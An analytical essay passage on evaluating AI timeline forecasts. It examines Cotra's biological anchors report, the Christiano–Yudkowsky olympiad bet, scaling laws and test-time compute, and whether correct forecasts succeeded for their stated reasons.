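Crox's 2030 date for general AI depends about as much on a guess about what current systems can automate as on Epoch's measurements. Alexander's version, in which the date comes from putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, leaves out the guess. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also argued that the model's compute requirement was too high, because AI systems of 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and he cut it from 10<sup>36</sup> operations to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>. That change alone gave 2032, and both together gave late 2028. His headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios for full automation: a fast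 one (2026), a central one (2027 or 2028) and a pessimistic one (2035).

According to a 2026 reply to Alexander on LessWrong, some bad guesses do little damage because their errors partly cancel. Suppose an estimate multiplies five quantities and each guess is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. The typical error of the product is then about 2<sup>√5</sup>, or a little under 5, which is tolerable when estimating the number of car dealerships in a country. But Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was a yearly rate, and an error in a rate grows every year. Her estimate was off by a factor of 2.3 in the first year, which becomes more than 4,000 after ten.

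A premise can also turn out true by luck. One commenter on Alexander's essay argued that the launch of ChatGPT made investment take off, and that OpenAI could easily have released it badly or not at all. Alexander answered that Cotra had thought companies were being silly not to spend more on compute and would soon start to. If he is right, spending rose for roughly the reason she gave. The commenter still has a point about timing, since a company that saw the case for spending in 2020 might have acted on it in 2022 or 2027.

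### One study of image recognition

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy that the network AlexNet reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

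Cotra also considered commercial software for a class of optimisation problems, which had halved its solving time about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017 on fixed hardware. She compared this with an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace, whose halving times ran from 13 to 36 months according to a colleague who knew it well. She then adjusted the rate downwards because researchers could aim directly at a benchmark such as ImageNet but not at the cost of training a transformative model, and because cutting that cost might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

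The adjustment went in the wrong direction, though these reasons were sensible and Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in it. Alexander explains the error through later research, which found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the obvious savings. Frontier models had much more room for improvement. Even without the downward adjustment, the forecast would have been too slow, because an algorithmic rate of 1.7 instead of 1.3 would have shortened the time to the crossing only from 21.6 years to about 18.

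The estimate that corrects hers is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gain from a new method as the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. That factor may depend on the level chosen, because some methods, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help large models more than small ones. Some tweaks work on only one family of models. Researchers also find it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

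Several estimates do agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between 2.8x and 4x a year: Epoch's halving time of about 8 months (2.8x a year), a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and about 3x, which Gundlach and colleagues obtained from the prices of open models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post notes that the standard estimate of 3 times a year, from Ho and colleagues, uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Using models from 2023 to 2025 and including later stages of training, it finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year. One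 commenter objected that this result depends on two or three models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which let later models match them with far less compute. Excluding those two or three models, the commenter argued, would probably bring the estimate back towards the earlier ones.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference to the date. If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year, the value Crox used in his pessimistic scenario, the twelve orders of magnitude take about 16 years and end in 2036. With the same growth in compute, but with MIRI's catch-up rates applied at the frontier from 2023 onwards, they would end between late 2026 and early 2028. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so these earlier dates are probably too early. But a judge who replaces Cotra's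 1.3 with a firm 3.0 repeats part of her mistake, which was to use a single number for something nobody had measured well.

### False premises that do no harm

In *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005), Ted Warfield argues that people can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise, which philosophers had long assumed was impossible. In his example, a speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 52 people, but it seems absurd to deny that he knows he has enough handouts.

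Peter Klein's *Useful False Beliefs* (2008) sets out conditions under which such a falsehood does no harm. The person must be justified in the false belief and reach her conclusion because of it. The false belief must also entail a truth that is enough to justify the conclusion, and her evidence for the false belief must support that truth too. For example, "there are 53 people here" entails "there are fewer than 100 people here", and the speaker's count supports both. Martin Montminy and others reply that the speaker knows in spite of the false belief, because he already had good grounds for the weaker claim. Someone judging a forecast doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view she has to look for a weaker truth that could justify the same conclusion.

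She should also check that the conclusion is still supported once the facts are known. If the speaker learns that he miscounted by one, he still has good reason to think that 100 handouts will be enough. But when Smith, in Gettier's Case II, learns that Jones doesn't own a Ford, he has no reason left to believe that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

Cotra's false premise undermines one of her conclusions but not another. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, they improve by at least that much. This weaker claim is true on every estimate above, and her evidence supported it. So her mistake doesn't weaken the conclusion that transformative AI is more likely than not by 2052, provided that she didn't badly underestimate *R*. But her claim that the chance by 2031 is only 10% depends on algorithms improving no faster than she assumed, and they improved faster. A commenter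 on Alexander's essay remembered taking only the first kind of conclusion from the report in 2020. It had seemed to argue that people should expect general AI by 2050 even without breakthroughs, at a time when many readers needed convincing that it could come so soon.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on related grounds. He saw it as a tool for informing people's views about dates, not a complete method for arriving at them, and pointed out that the report presents itself this way. His defence matters for the record that a judge makes at the start, because Cotra's model made a conditional claim that the dates follow if developers rely on present methods and the trends continue. It also fits how some people used the report. Kokotajlo reportedly kept the framework but replaced the biological estimates of the compute requirement with his own. But such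 a tool can still mislead people, and anyone who left the settings alone came away thinking that a date around 2030 had less than a one in ten chance.

### Errors that cancel

Physics has a famous case of a right answer from a wrong theory. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld worked out the fine structure of hydrogen, the tiny splitting of its spectral lines, by assuming that the electron travels around the nucleus in elliptical orbits, fast enough for relativity to matter. Electrons don't follow such orbits, and they have a property called spin, which was then unknown. Yet in 1928 physicists derived exactly the same formula for the energy levels from Paul Dirac's equation, which accounts for both the electron's wave nature and its spin.

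The two omissions offset each other. Sommerfeld's formula contains a whole number, *k*. Treating the electron as a wave shifts this number by a half, and adding spin shifts it by another half, so it ends up whole again. Correcting only the first omission makes the theory worse. Erwin Schrödinger tried a relativistic wave theory without spin, which predicts a splitting of hydrogen's second energy level 8/3 times as large as the real one. Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that Sommerfeld's formula agrees with the later theory because the two share a hidden symmetry. If so, Sommerfeld was less lucky than he seems, although he had no way of knowing about the symmetry.

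No single true claim in Sommerfeld's picture could have supported his conclusion in place of the false ones, as "fewer than 100" could for Warfield's speaker. This suggests a test for offsetting errors. A judge corrects the premises one at a time, then all together, and checks whether the conclusion changes. If it never changes, the errors were harmless. If correcting one premise changes the conclusion and also correcting another restores it, the forecaster needed both mistakes to reach it.

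Cotra's anchors may have worked like this. Alexander thinks several of them were wrong. By the time he wrote, METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models, had found models that could do tasks of several hours, which ruled out the idea that a horizon of seconds would be enough for general AI. A horizon of years also seems unnecessary to him, since most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. On that guess, he says, each of the report's three horizons was wrong by at least a factor of ten.

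He then argues that this hardly matters. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving an average close to the anchor he finds most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. Using only that anchor gives nearly the same date. Alexander says that either the method was working as intended or Cotra was lucky, and that it is "still hard to tell" which.

The LessWrong reply argues for the second view. It describes an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth for next year, with a 10th percentile of −100% because Christ might return and end all work, and a 90th percentile of 10,000,000% because aliens might share their technology. The two extremes cancel, but nobody would trust the 2.5% forecast, because someone who takes such extremes seriously has probably not thought well about ordinary growth either. The author admits that the comparison is ridiculous, and it is unfair in one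 respect. At most one of several rival hypotheses can be right, so an average over them will include wrong ones. Giving the evolution anchor a small weight is therefore a mistake only if even that weight is more than the hypothesis deserves.

Errors also cancel only when they point in different directions. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* (2026), found a possible error of a different kind. To convert from brains to machines, Cotra had to estimate how much worse the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain, and she put the gap at 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. Her reference points included how much less efficient a dialysis machine is than a kidney, how much more efficient a solar panel is than a leaf, and the energy efficiency of a graphics chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these have little to do with machine learning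 in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

His objection is serious because algorithms improve so much over 20 years. At Cotra's own rate, a factor of 1.3 a year, they improve by 2.3 orders of magnitude in that time, almost the entire gap she was estimating. At a factor of 3 a year, they improve by 9.5 orders of magnitude. A method that gives the same gap in 2000, 2020 and 2040 therefore can't be measuring where algorithms stood in any of those years. If several anchors used this gap estimate, its error shifted them all in the same direction, and averaging them would not have removed it.

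If Cotra's starting point was wrong by the full 2.5 orders of magnitude, the crossing time changes by about four and a half years with growth of 3.6 times a year, but by less than two and a half years with growth of 10.7 times. So a mistake about the starting point changes the forecast less than the mistake about algorithmic progress did. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed the point, which leaves the requirement *R* as the least tested premise in the report. He says that a corrected forecast gives about 2030 and that this matches current opinion, but that compares one set of estimates with another. If general AI arrives in 2030, a judge will still need to find out whether it took anything like 10<sup>35</sup> effective operations.

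### Checking the critics

Critics can also be right for the wrong reasons, so their premises need checking too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, attacked the report in a 2021 essay. He distrusted the biological anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which an engineer could not have built in 1900 but could in 1920, a change that no steady rate of improvement describes. Yudkowsky also argued that if the current approach would only pay off in the 2050s, people would probably find a better one before then. Alexander restates this as the claim that general AI will come sooner than Cotra thinks, either because deep learning pays off quickly or because somebody invents a new paradigm.

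So far only the first has happened, if either has. Alexander calls the reasoning "basically on the mark". It resembles Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona, since Yudkowsky argued mainly for one half of the disjunction and events have so far favoured the other. Smith had no grounds for placing Brown in Barcelona. Whether Yudkowsky was also lucky depends on his grounds for the half that events have favoured.

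In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky said that an improvement well within deep learning would be enough to upset the report's calculation if it made costs halve faster than every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of a model at a time. Tripling efficiency each year halves the cost about every seven and a half months, so his condition was met by a wide margin, whichever techniques were responsible. He was in a much better position than Smith because he had identified the premise that failed, and the direction in which it failed, before the evidence was in.

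His second piece of evidence is weaker. Replying to Alexander in 2026, Yudkowsky said he had meant things like test-time compute and the use of reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning, but hadn't spelled this out because he didn't want to draw attention to it. That may well be true, but he only said so afterwards.

People still disagree about how much these techniques changed. Alexander accepts that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024 but thinks the effect is too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The LessWrong reply estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If models kept improving anyway, training compute doesn't explain all of the progress, and Yudkowsky's objection looks stronger. The reply concludes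 that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better, but this goes too far because neither forecast has resolved. Yudkowsky's claim was also easier to satisfy, since any date well before 2050 would count.

Another commenter suggested that the premises may never have determined the date, because social pressure may have made some conclusions feel reasonable and others absurd, without anyone intending to deceive. A higher figure for algorithmic progress would then have led Cotra to adjust something else. As evidence, the commenter noted that she shortened her forecast in 2022, in the same direction as prevailing opinion, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion. Alexander was not persuaded, because hardly anybody had measured algorithmic progress when she wrote the report, so she had little room to choose a convenient number. He is probably right about that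 input, but she had plenty of room in choosing the weights on the anchors. An audit of the premises can't settle the disagreement, because it can only show what would follow if the premises had produced the date.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism. He argued that the model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper indefinitely, there will eventually be enough compute for almost any requirement. Alexander thinks this criticism was misdirected, because developers seem on course to reach general AI before the end of Moore's Law could make much difference. The premise that failed was Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist mentioned, almost in passing, that she had based it on one paper about image classifiers and had spent the least time on it.

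He deserves credit for seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that this number was badly supported. But he didn't say whether the true rate would be higher or lower, only that readers should trust the dates even less. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also criticised the report for using single fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute, instead of ranges that could change over time. Cotra had let readers change the settings, but that shows them only the alternatives they think of trying. If her own calculation had included rates anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times a year, it would have given the early 2030s a good deal more than 10%, and the dates would have reflected the uncertainty she described so frankly in the text.

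## Checking whether it happened for the stated reason: olympiad gold and scaling

Even if all of a forecast's premises are true, it can come true by luck because something else caused the outcome, as with John Lock's front door. So the third step in judging a forecast is to compare how the forecaster expected the outcome to come about with how it actually did.

The route a forecaster predicted will never match the actual one in every detail, so a judge has to decide how large a difference matters. She can start with what the forecaster said at the time he was relying on. If it helped produce the outcome, he was right for at least part of the reason he gave. If it didn't, she should ask whether it would have produced the outcome by the deadline without the actual cause. Suppose someone predicts that a friend will be at dinner by eight because he is coming by train, but the friend gets a lift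 instead. The prediction was very lucky if a strike had cancelled the train, but not if the train ran on time.

On this test, a correct forecast is lucky when the factor the forecaster relied on neither contributed to the outcome nor would have been enough on its own. John's locking of the door fails both parts, because his wife had undone it and could easily have left the door open. The result for Hsu's Go forecast is mixed, because faster hardware contributed to AlphaGo's win but exhaustive search did not.

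### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school pupils. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems and prove their answers. Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold.

In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI founder who had attacked Cotra's report, about whether AI progress is smooth enough to predict. They looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve before AI transformed the world. The best they found was whether an AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano started at under 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten past IMO papers.

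Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a LessWrong post of February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the olympiad could win gold there under the usual time limits. Silver would not count, because Christiano thought a silver or bronze much more likely than gold (perhaps 20%). They bet what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests, but Yudkowsky made no forecast on that.

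When traders on the prediction site Manifold asked for details about the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano confirmed that a model built after a contest could not qualify by solving that contest's problems. Another trader reported that Christiano would concede whether the AI wrote its proofs in ordinary or formal language, so the terms specified the result but not the method.

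In 2021, neither man described in detail how AI would reach olympiad gold. Yudkowsky sensed a lot of unused potential in machine theorem-proving. He thought the field might need an enabling idea like the one behind AlphaGo, not just a bigger budget, and that this idea might already be in one of a thousand papers he hadn't read.

Christiano's argument was about the contest. He thought a serious effort might produce a machine that could solve 20 to 40% of the problems, and gold usually requires solving five out of six. Of the ten contest papers he checked, four looked out of reach, four tough but possible, and two possible. His estimate rose mainly because he had forgotten how often four problems are enough for gold, so the change had little to do with AI. He also admitted that the forecast tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

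The commenters under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* were more specific. One, who had served on the jury of a contest considered harder than the IMO, thought existing software could already solve most olympiad geometry problems once someone had translated them into algebra. On a paper with two geometry problems, solving both would earn 14 points. He thought there was an over 50% chance that machines would solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024, and a specialised program might then need only one more problem of medium difficulty. He thought such a program could score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve the hard combinatorics problem at the end.

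Another commenter pointed out that problem 3 of the 2005 olympiad has a one-line proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The proof uses a tactic, or ready-made routine, that rewrites an expression as a sum of squares. Christiano agreed that geometry and inequalities of this kind would be very easy for machines. He worried that a mediocre system with four attempts might get an easy year. So his 8% already included some chance of a gold that would show little about AI in general, which was partly why he also made a forecast about the hardest problem.

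### Where the gold came from

In 2024, progress seemed to be following the commenters' route. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) examined how AI systems had solved olympiad problems. AlphaProof had proved the very hard problem 6 by applying the given property over and over, in a long and tedious case analysis that no human would want to write. It had failed on both combinatorics problems, where this kind of grinding was not possible. The post gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025, provided that Google released a result, and attributed almost all of that chance to more grinding.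 It gave large language models a 60% chance of solving three problems, for a bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. Around then, when the price on Manifold implied an 82% chance of gold, a trader there was also thinking "more AlphaProof than o4" (o4 is an OpenAI language model).

Two language models reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. One was an experimental OpenAI model, which the company announced on 19 July had scored 35 points out of 42. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the human time limits without tools or internet access. Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" rather than any method specific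 to mathematics. His colleague Noam Brown said the model thought for hours, whereas OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds.

Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported the same score for a Google model in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The model also worked in ordinary language within the time limit. Google had trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques, and it explored several possible solutions in parallel. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, according to Willison's post on the Google result. Since problem 3 was among the five, the event that Epoch AI's post had given a 5% chance happened twice.

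The evidence for the two results differs slightly, because IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its own. The IMO checked only the proofs, not how Google's system had produced them. Google also gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems, which makes the method look less general. But according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a version without this material reached the same score.

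The Manifold market was to settle once either man acknowledged the result. A later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* says the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

| Forecast | Expected route | Did gold come that way? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least 16% | Some enabling technique, which he didn't name | Arguably, but the description fits many routes |
| Jury member, 2022: a good chance in a favourable year | A geometry solver and other special-purpose tools | No, though the 2024 silver came largely this way |
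| Epoch AI, 2025: 70% | AlphaProof grinding through formal proofs | No |
| Epoch AI, 2025: 5% | A language model solving problem 3 or 6, or showing creativity | Yes, by solving problem 3 |

Someone who forecast gold because of AlphaProof would have been right about the outcome but for the wrong reason. Formal proof seems to have contributed little to the result, although Google trained its model on theorem-proving data and Epoch AI thought some of this might come from AlphaProof. It is harder to say whether AlphaProof would have won gold without the language models. Google's announcement gave no AlphaProof score for 2025, but a careful observer had put its chance of gold at 70%. This forecaster was only moderately lucky, because gold could have been won in at least two ways and the one he picked had a good chance of working.

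Yudkowsky's reason, by contrast, was compatible with almost any technical advance. Brown said that OpenAI had developed new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and a judge could call this the enabling idea. Yudkowsky also said in 2026 that test-time compute was among the things he had in mind when he criticised Cotra's report. But he didn't single it out in what he wrote about the olympiad in 2021. His main claim was that the future contains more surprises than Christiano allowed for. Testing that requires counting surprises over many questions, so comparing routes on one question isn't enough. Christiano had accepted in advance that a gold would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

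Christiano's reasoning also held up better than his forecast of gold. He was most confident that machines would fail on the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method. Both systems failed on problem 6 in 2025. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's definition of "hardest" switched to problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on problem 3. He wrote the exception into the rule in 2022, so he could not have invented it to explain away the result. One commenter wrongly thought machines were more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold.

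### What the bet was worth

Christiano measured credit in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. The credit a forecaster earns over a rival is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that they gave to what happened. If gold came, Yudkowsky would earn

log<sub>2</sub>(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if it didn't, Christiano would earn

log<sub>2</sub>(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

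which he rounded to an eighth. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. If no AI had won gold, she would have given Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's.

The asymmetry is fair, because both men thought Yudkowsky was less likely to win. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Both expected to learn very little from the bet, and both knew there was a small chance of a large update against Christiano. He would have had to win seven or eight such bets to make up for losing one, which is one reason he wanted a bigger portfolio of them.

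Christiano's post originally recommended the full update to readers, doubling Yudkowsky's weight if he won. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, and suggested multiplying by about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and by 1.005 if Christiano did. The commenter would also have wanted details, such as whether gold came in 2022 or 2025. Another commenter pointed out that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, whereas observers want to know whose general picture of AI is right. Observers also have other evidence about the two men, and it isn't independent of the bet. Christiano agreed that neither of them had particularly careful views on the olympiad. He moved the recommendation to a footnote, where he still endorsed the calculation in general but said it would be reasonable not to update much.

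A small model shows how these objections reduce the update. Suppose that there is a probability *q* that the figures of 16% and 8% really followed from the two men's general views of AI, and that otherwise both views implied the same 12%. After a gold, the ratio of their weights should be

(0.16*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*)) / (0.08*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*)).

This gives the full factor of 2 when *q* is 1, and 1.4 when *q* is one half. The commenter's 1.05 requires a *q* of about 0.07, which seems rather low for two people who had argued about AI for years. But Christiano's jump from 4% to 8% on learning how the medals work suggests that *q* was well short of 1.

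He had also written down how a gold would change his other beliefs, and how the gold was won matters here. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because he would take a gold as a sign that progress depended on social facts and engineering effort rather than smooth scaling. This second update fits a gold won by a dedicated theorem-proving project that nobody had funded before. It fits the actual gold much less well, because OpenAI credited general methods and more computation. The first update deserves more weight than he planned, because a general language model that can write olympiad proofs is stronger evidence about powerful AI than a geometry solver is.

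Christiano did move in that direction, though probably for many reasons. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) quotes him as writing in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

### The scaling law and its correction

Wei's phrase "test-time compute scaling" raises the harder question of whether AI progress came by the route that forecasters predicted. For several years the best-known argument for rapid progress was scaling, the idea that models would keep improving as developers trained larger ones on more data. Progress did continue, but from late 2024 much of the new computation went into reinforcement learning and longer answers, so people disagree about whether those who forecast scaling were right for the reason they gave.

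The argument started with a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published in January 2020. They measured a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As the compute *C* used in pre-training grew, the loss *L* fell along a smooth curve,

*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−κ</sup>,

with κ at about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the compute. These are steeply diminishing returns, but they are predictable. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes this point about the law and notes that it has held up surprisingly well as designs changed.

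Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how to divide additional compute between a bigger model and more training text, but their estimate was wrong. They found that the best model size grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup>, so with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times bigger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. They traced the disagreement partly to the way the earlier team had scheduled its training runs. To test the new rule, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Using the same compute, it beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only about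 300 billion tokens.

A forecaster who relied on Kaplan's law in 2020 therefore had one false premise, but was still right that more compute would lower the loss. If anything, the forecast was too cautious, because the corrected recipe reached a lower loss with the same compute. The false premise did harm developers who followed the original recipe and built models too big for their training data.

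Loss is also not what most people wanted to forecast. By 2021, critics of trend extrapolation had already objected that a graph of falling loss doesn't show which abilities will appear when. Inferring from lower loss that a model will be more useful requires a premise that the scaling law does not supply.

### *Situational Awareness* and the turn to test-time compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took that further step explicitly in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. GPT-4 used several orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, and he thought this increase had taken models from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright secondary-school pupil in four years. He expected effective compute to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, and concluded that general AI by 2027 was "strikingly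 plausible".

The third component of his argument, besides bigger training runs and better algorithms, was what he called "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. One of his examples was test-time compute. Models at the time could use a few hundred tokens of coherent thought on a problem, which he compared to a few minutes of human work. He guessed that if they could use millions, the equivalent of months, the gain might match three more orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. In September 2024, three months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

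His forecast for 2027 hasn't resolved, so any verdict on it is provisional, but a judge can already compare the route he predicted with the one progress has taken. One reading is that compute still drove progress, as the scaling forecasters had said. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking both use compute. Wiblin says coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025, though nobody had visibly solved any of the problems that were supposed to be holding them back, and finds no better explanation than that "scaling and reinforcement learning worked".

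Wiblin's second piece of evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026. On Anthropic's own version of a broad capability index, it made roughly six months of progress in three. Anthropic seems to have trained it from scratch at perhaps five times the size of its previous models, so a larger pre-training run could explain the jump. If so, scaling up pre-training was still producing gains in 2026. But the size is a rumour, and Wiblin warns that he has only two data points, two months apart.

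Some of the gains that people credit to better algorithms may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms made pre-training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2017 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes: replacing an older type of network with the transformer, and dividing compute between model and data in Hoffmann's proportions. Both changes help more at larger scale, so if the estimate is right, part of the algorithmic gain depended on growing budgets. The estimate relies on extrapolation, though, and its total is much smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by the standard figure of 2.8 times a year.

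The other reading is that a new cause of progress replaced the one the forecasters had named. GPT-5 is the clearest case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. Kaplan's law does not predict this. The timing also suggests a change. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and then two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

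*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes a shift from a first phase, in which gains came almost entirely from training, to a second, in which they come from both training and inference, the running of a finished model. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every answer, and very complex problems may need thousands of times more inference compute than before.

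The second phase has no established scaling law comparable to Kaplan's. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* reports signs that similar regularities hold for reinforcement learning and test-time compute, but no consensus on their mathematical form. If they do hold, "more compute, better models" will have described both phases well. Someone who used the 2020 exponent to forecast the models of 2025 would still have relied on a curve for a different process.

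Much of the disagreement arises because readers have different claims in mind. "More compute will keep producing better models" was true, and for the stated reason. "Larger pre-training runs will be the main source of improvement" was false for at least part of 2024 and 2025, although nobody knows how fast models would have improved if developers had only kept making them bigger. A forecaster who said only that scaling would continue should not get to choose the more accurate version afterwards. The same applies to critics. The psychologist Gary Marcus's forecast that deep learning would hit a wall looks a little better if it was only about pre-training, and a judge needs to know whether it was.

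Aschenbrenner does fairly well in the comparison. Before o1 appeared, he had named test-time compute, given a reason why it would matter and roughly estimated the gain. His forecast of effective compute is also on course to be right. Epoch measured growth of 10.7 times a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, four years add about 4.1 orders of magnitude, which is within his range and a little below his best guess. He has not yet earned credit for the step from five orders of magnitude to general AI, which a judge can't test until somebody has a system that clearly qualifies.

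Judges can also be wrong about how a result came about, and the evidence on this keeps changing. In January 2026 Wiblin thought that longer thinking might explain more than half of the gains of 2025, and that AI labour was on its way to costing more than human labour. By July he had partly withdrawn this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that on METR's software tasks the cost of a successful AI attempt had stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge, even as the tasks grew. Models did write hundreds or thousands of times more text than a few years earlier, but mostly because people were giving them bigger jobs. This single analysis of one benchmark changed his account of why models had improved in 2025, even though the year's results were already known.

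## Asking how easily the same method would have failed: trend lines

A forecast can have true premises, come true by the predicted route, and still be lucky. For example, the forecaster may have picked the only one of several reasonable datasets that gave the right answer. The fourth step in judging a forecast is therefore a variation test. The judge keeps the forecaster's method and changes whatever could easily have been different, such as the years of data, the measure of progress, the starting value or the type of curve. If most of these variants also give the right answer, then *h*, the probability of a hit given the method and the evidence, is high, and the forecaster wasn't very lucky. The variants stand in for Pritchard's nearby worlds, with the advantage that they can be calculated.

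The alternatives have to be ones the forecaster could have chosen at the time, which rules out a growth rate worked out a year later. If he gave a reason for a choice, the judge should consider it before she treats the choice as arbitrary. Using only data from 2024 onwards because a new training method arrived that year is different from doing so because the line looks better.

A forecast that stays the same under every variation can still be a bad one. If the data change enormously and the forecast date hardly moves, something other than the data produced the date.

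Trend extrapolation suits this test because it has few parts. It is also the method people disagree about most. Critics consider it naive to draw a line through a graph and extend it, while defenders point out that it often works better than asking experts.

### Backtests on other technologies

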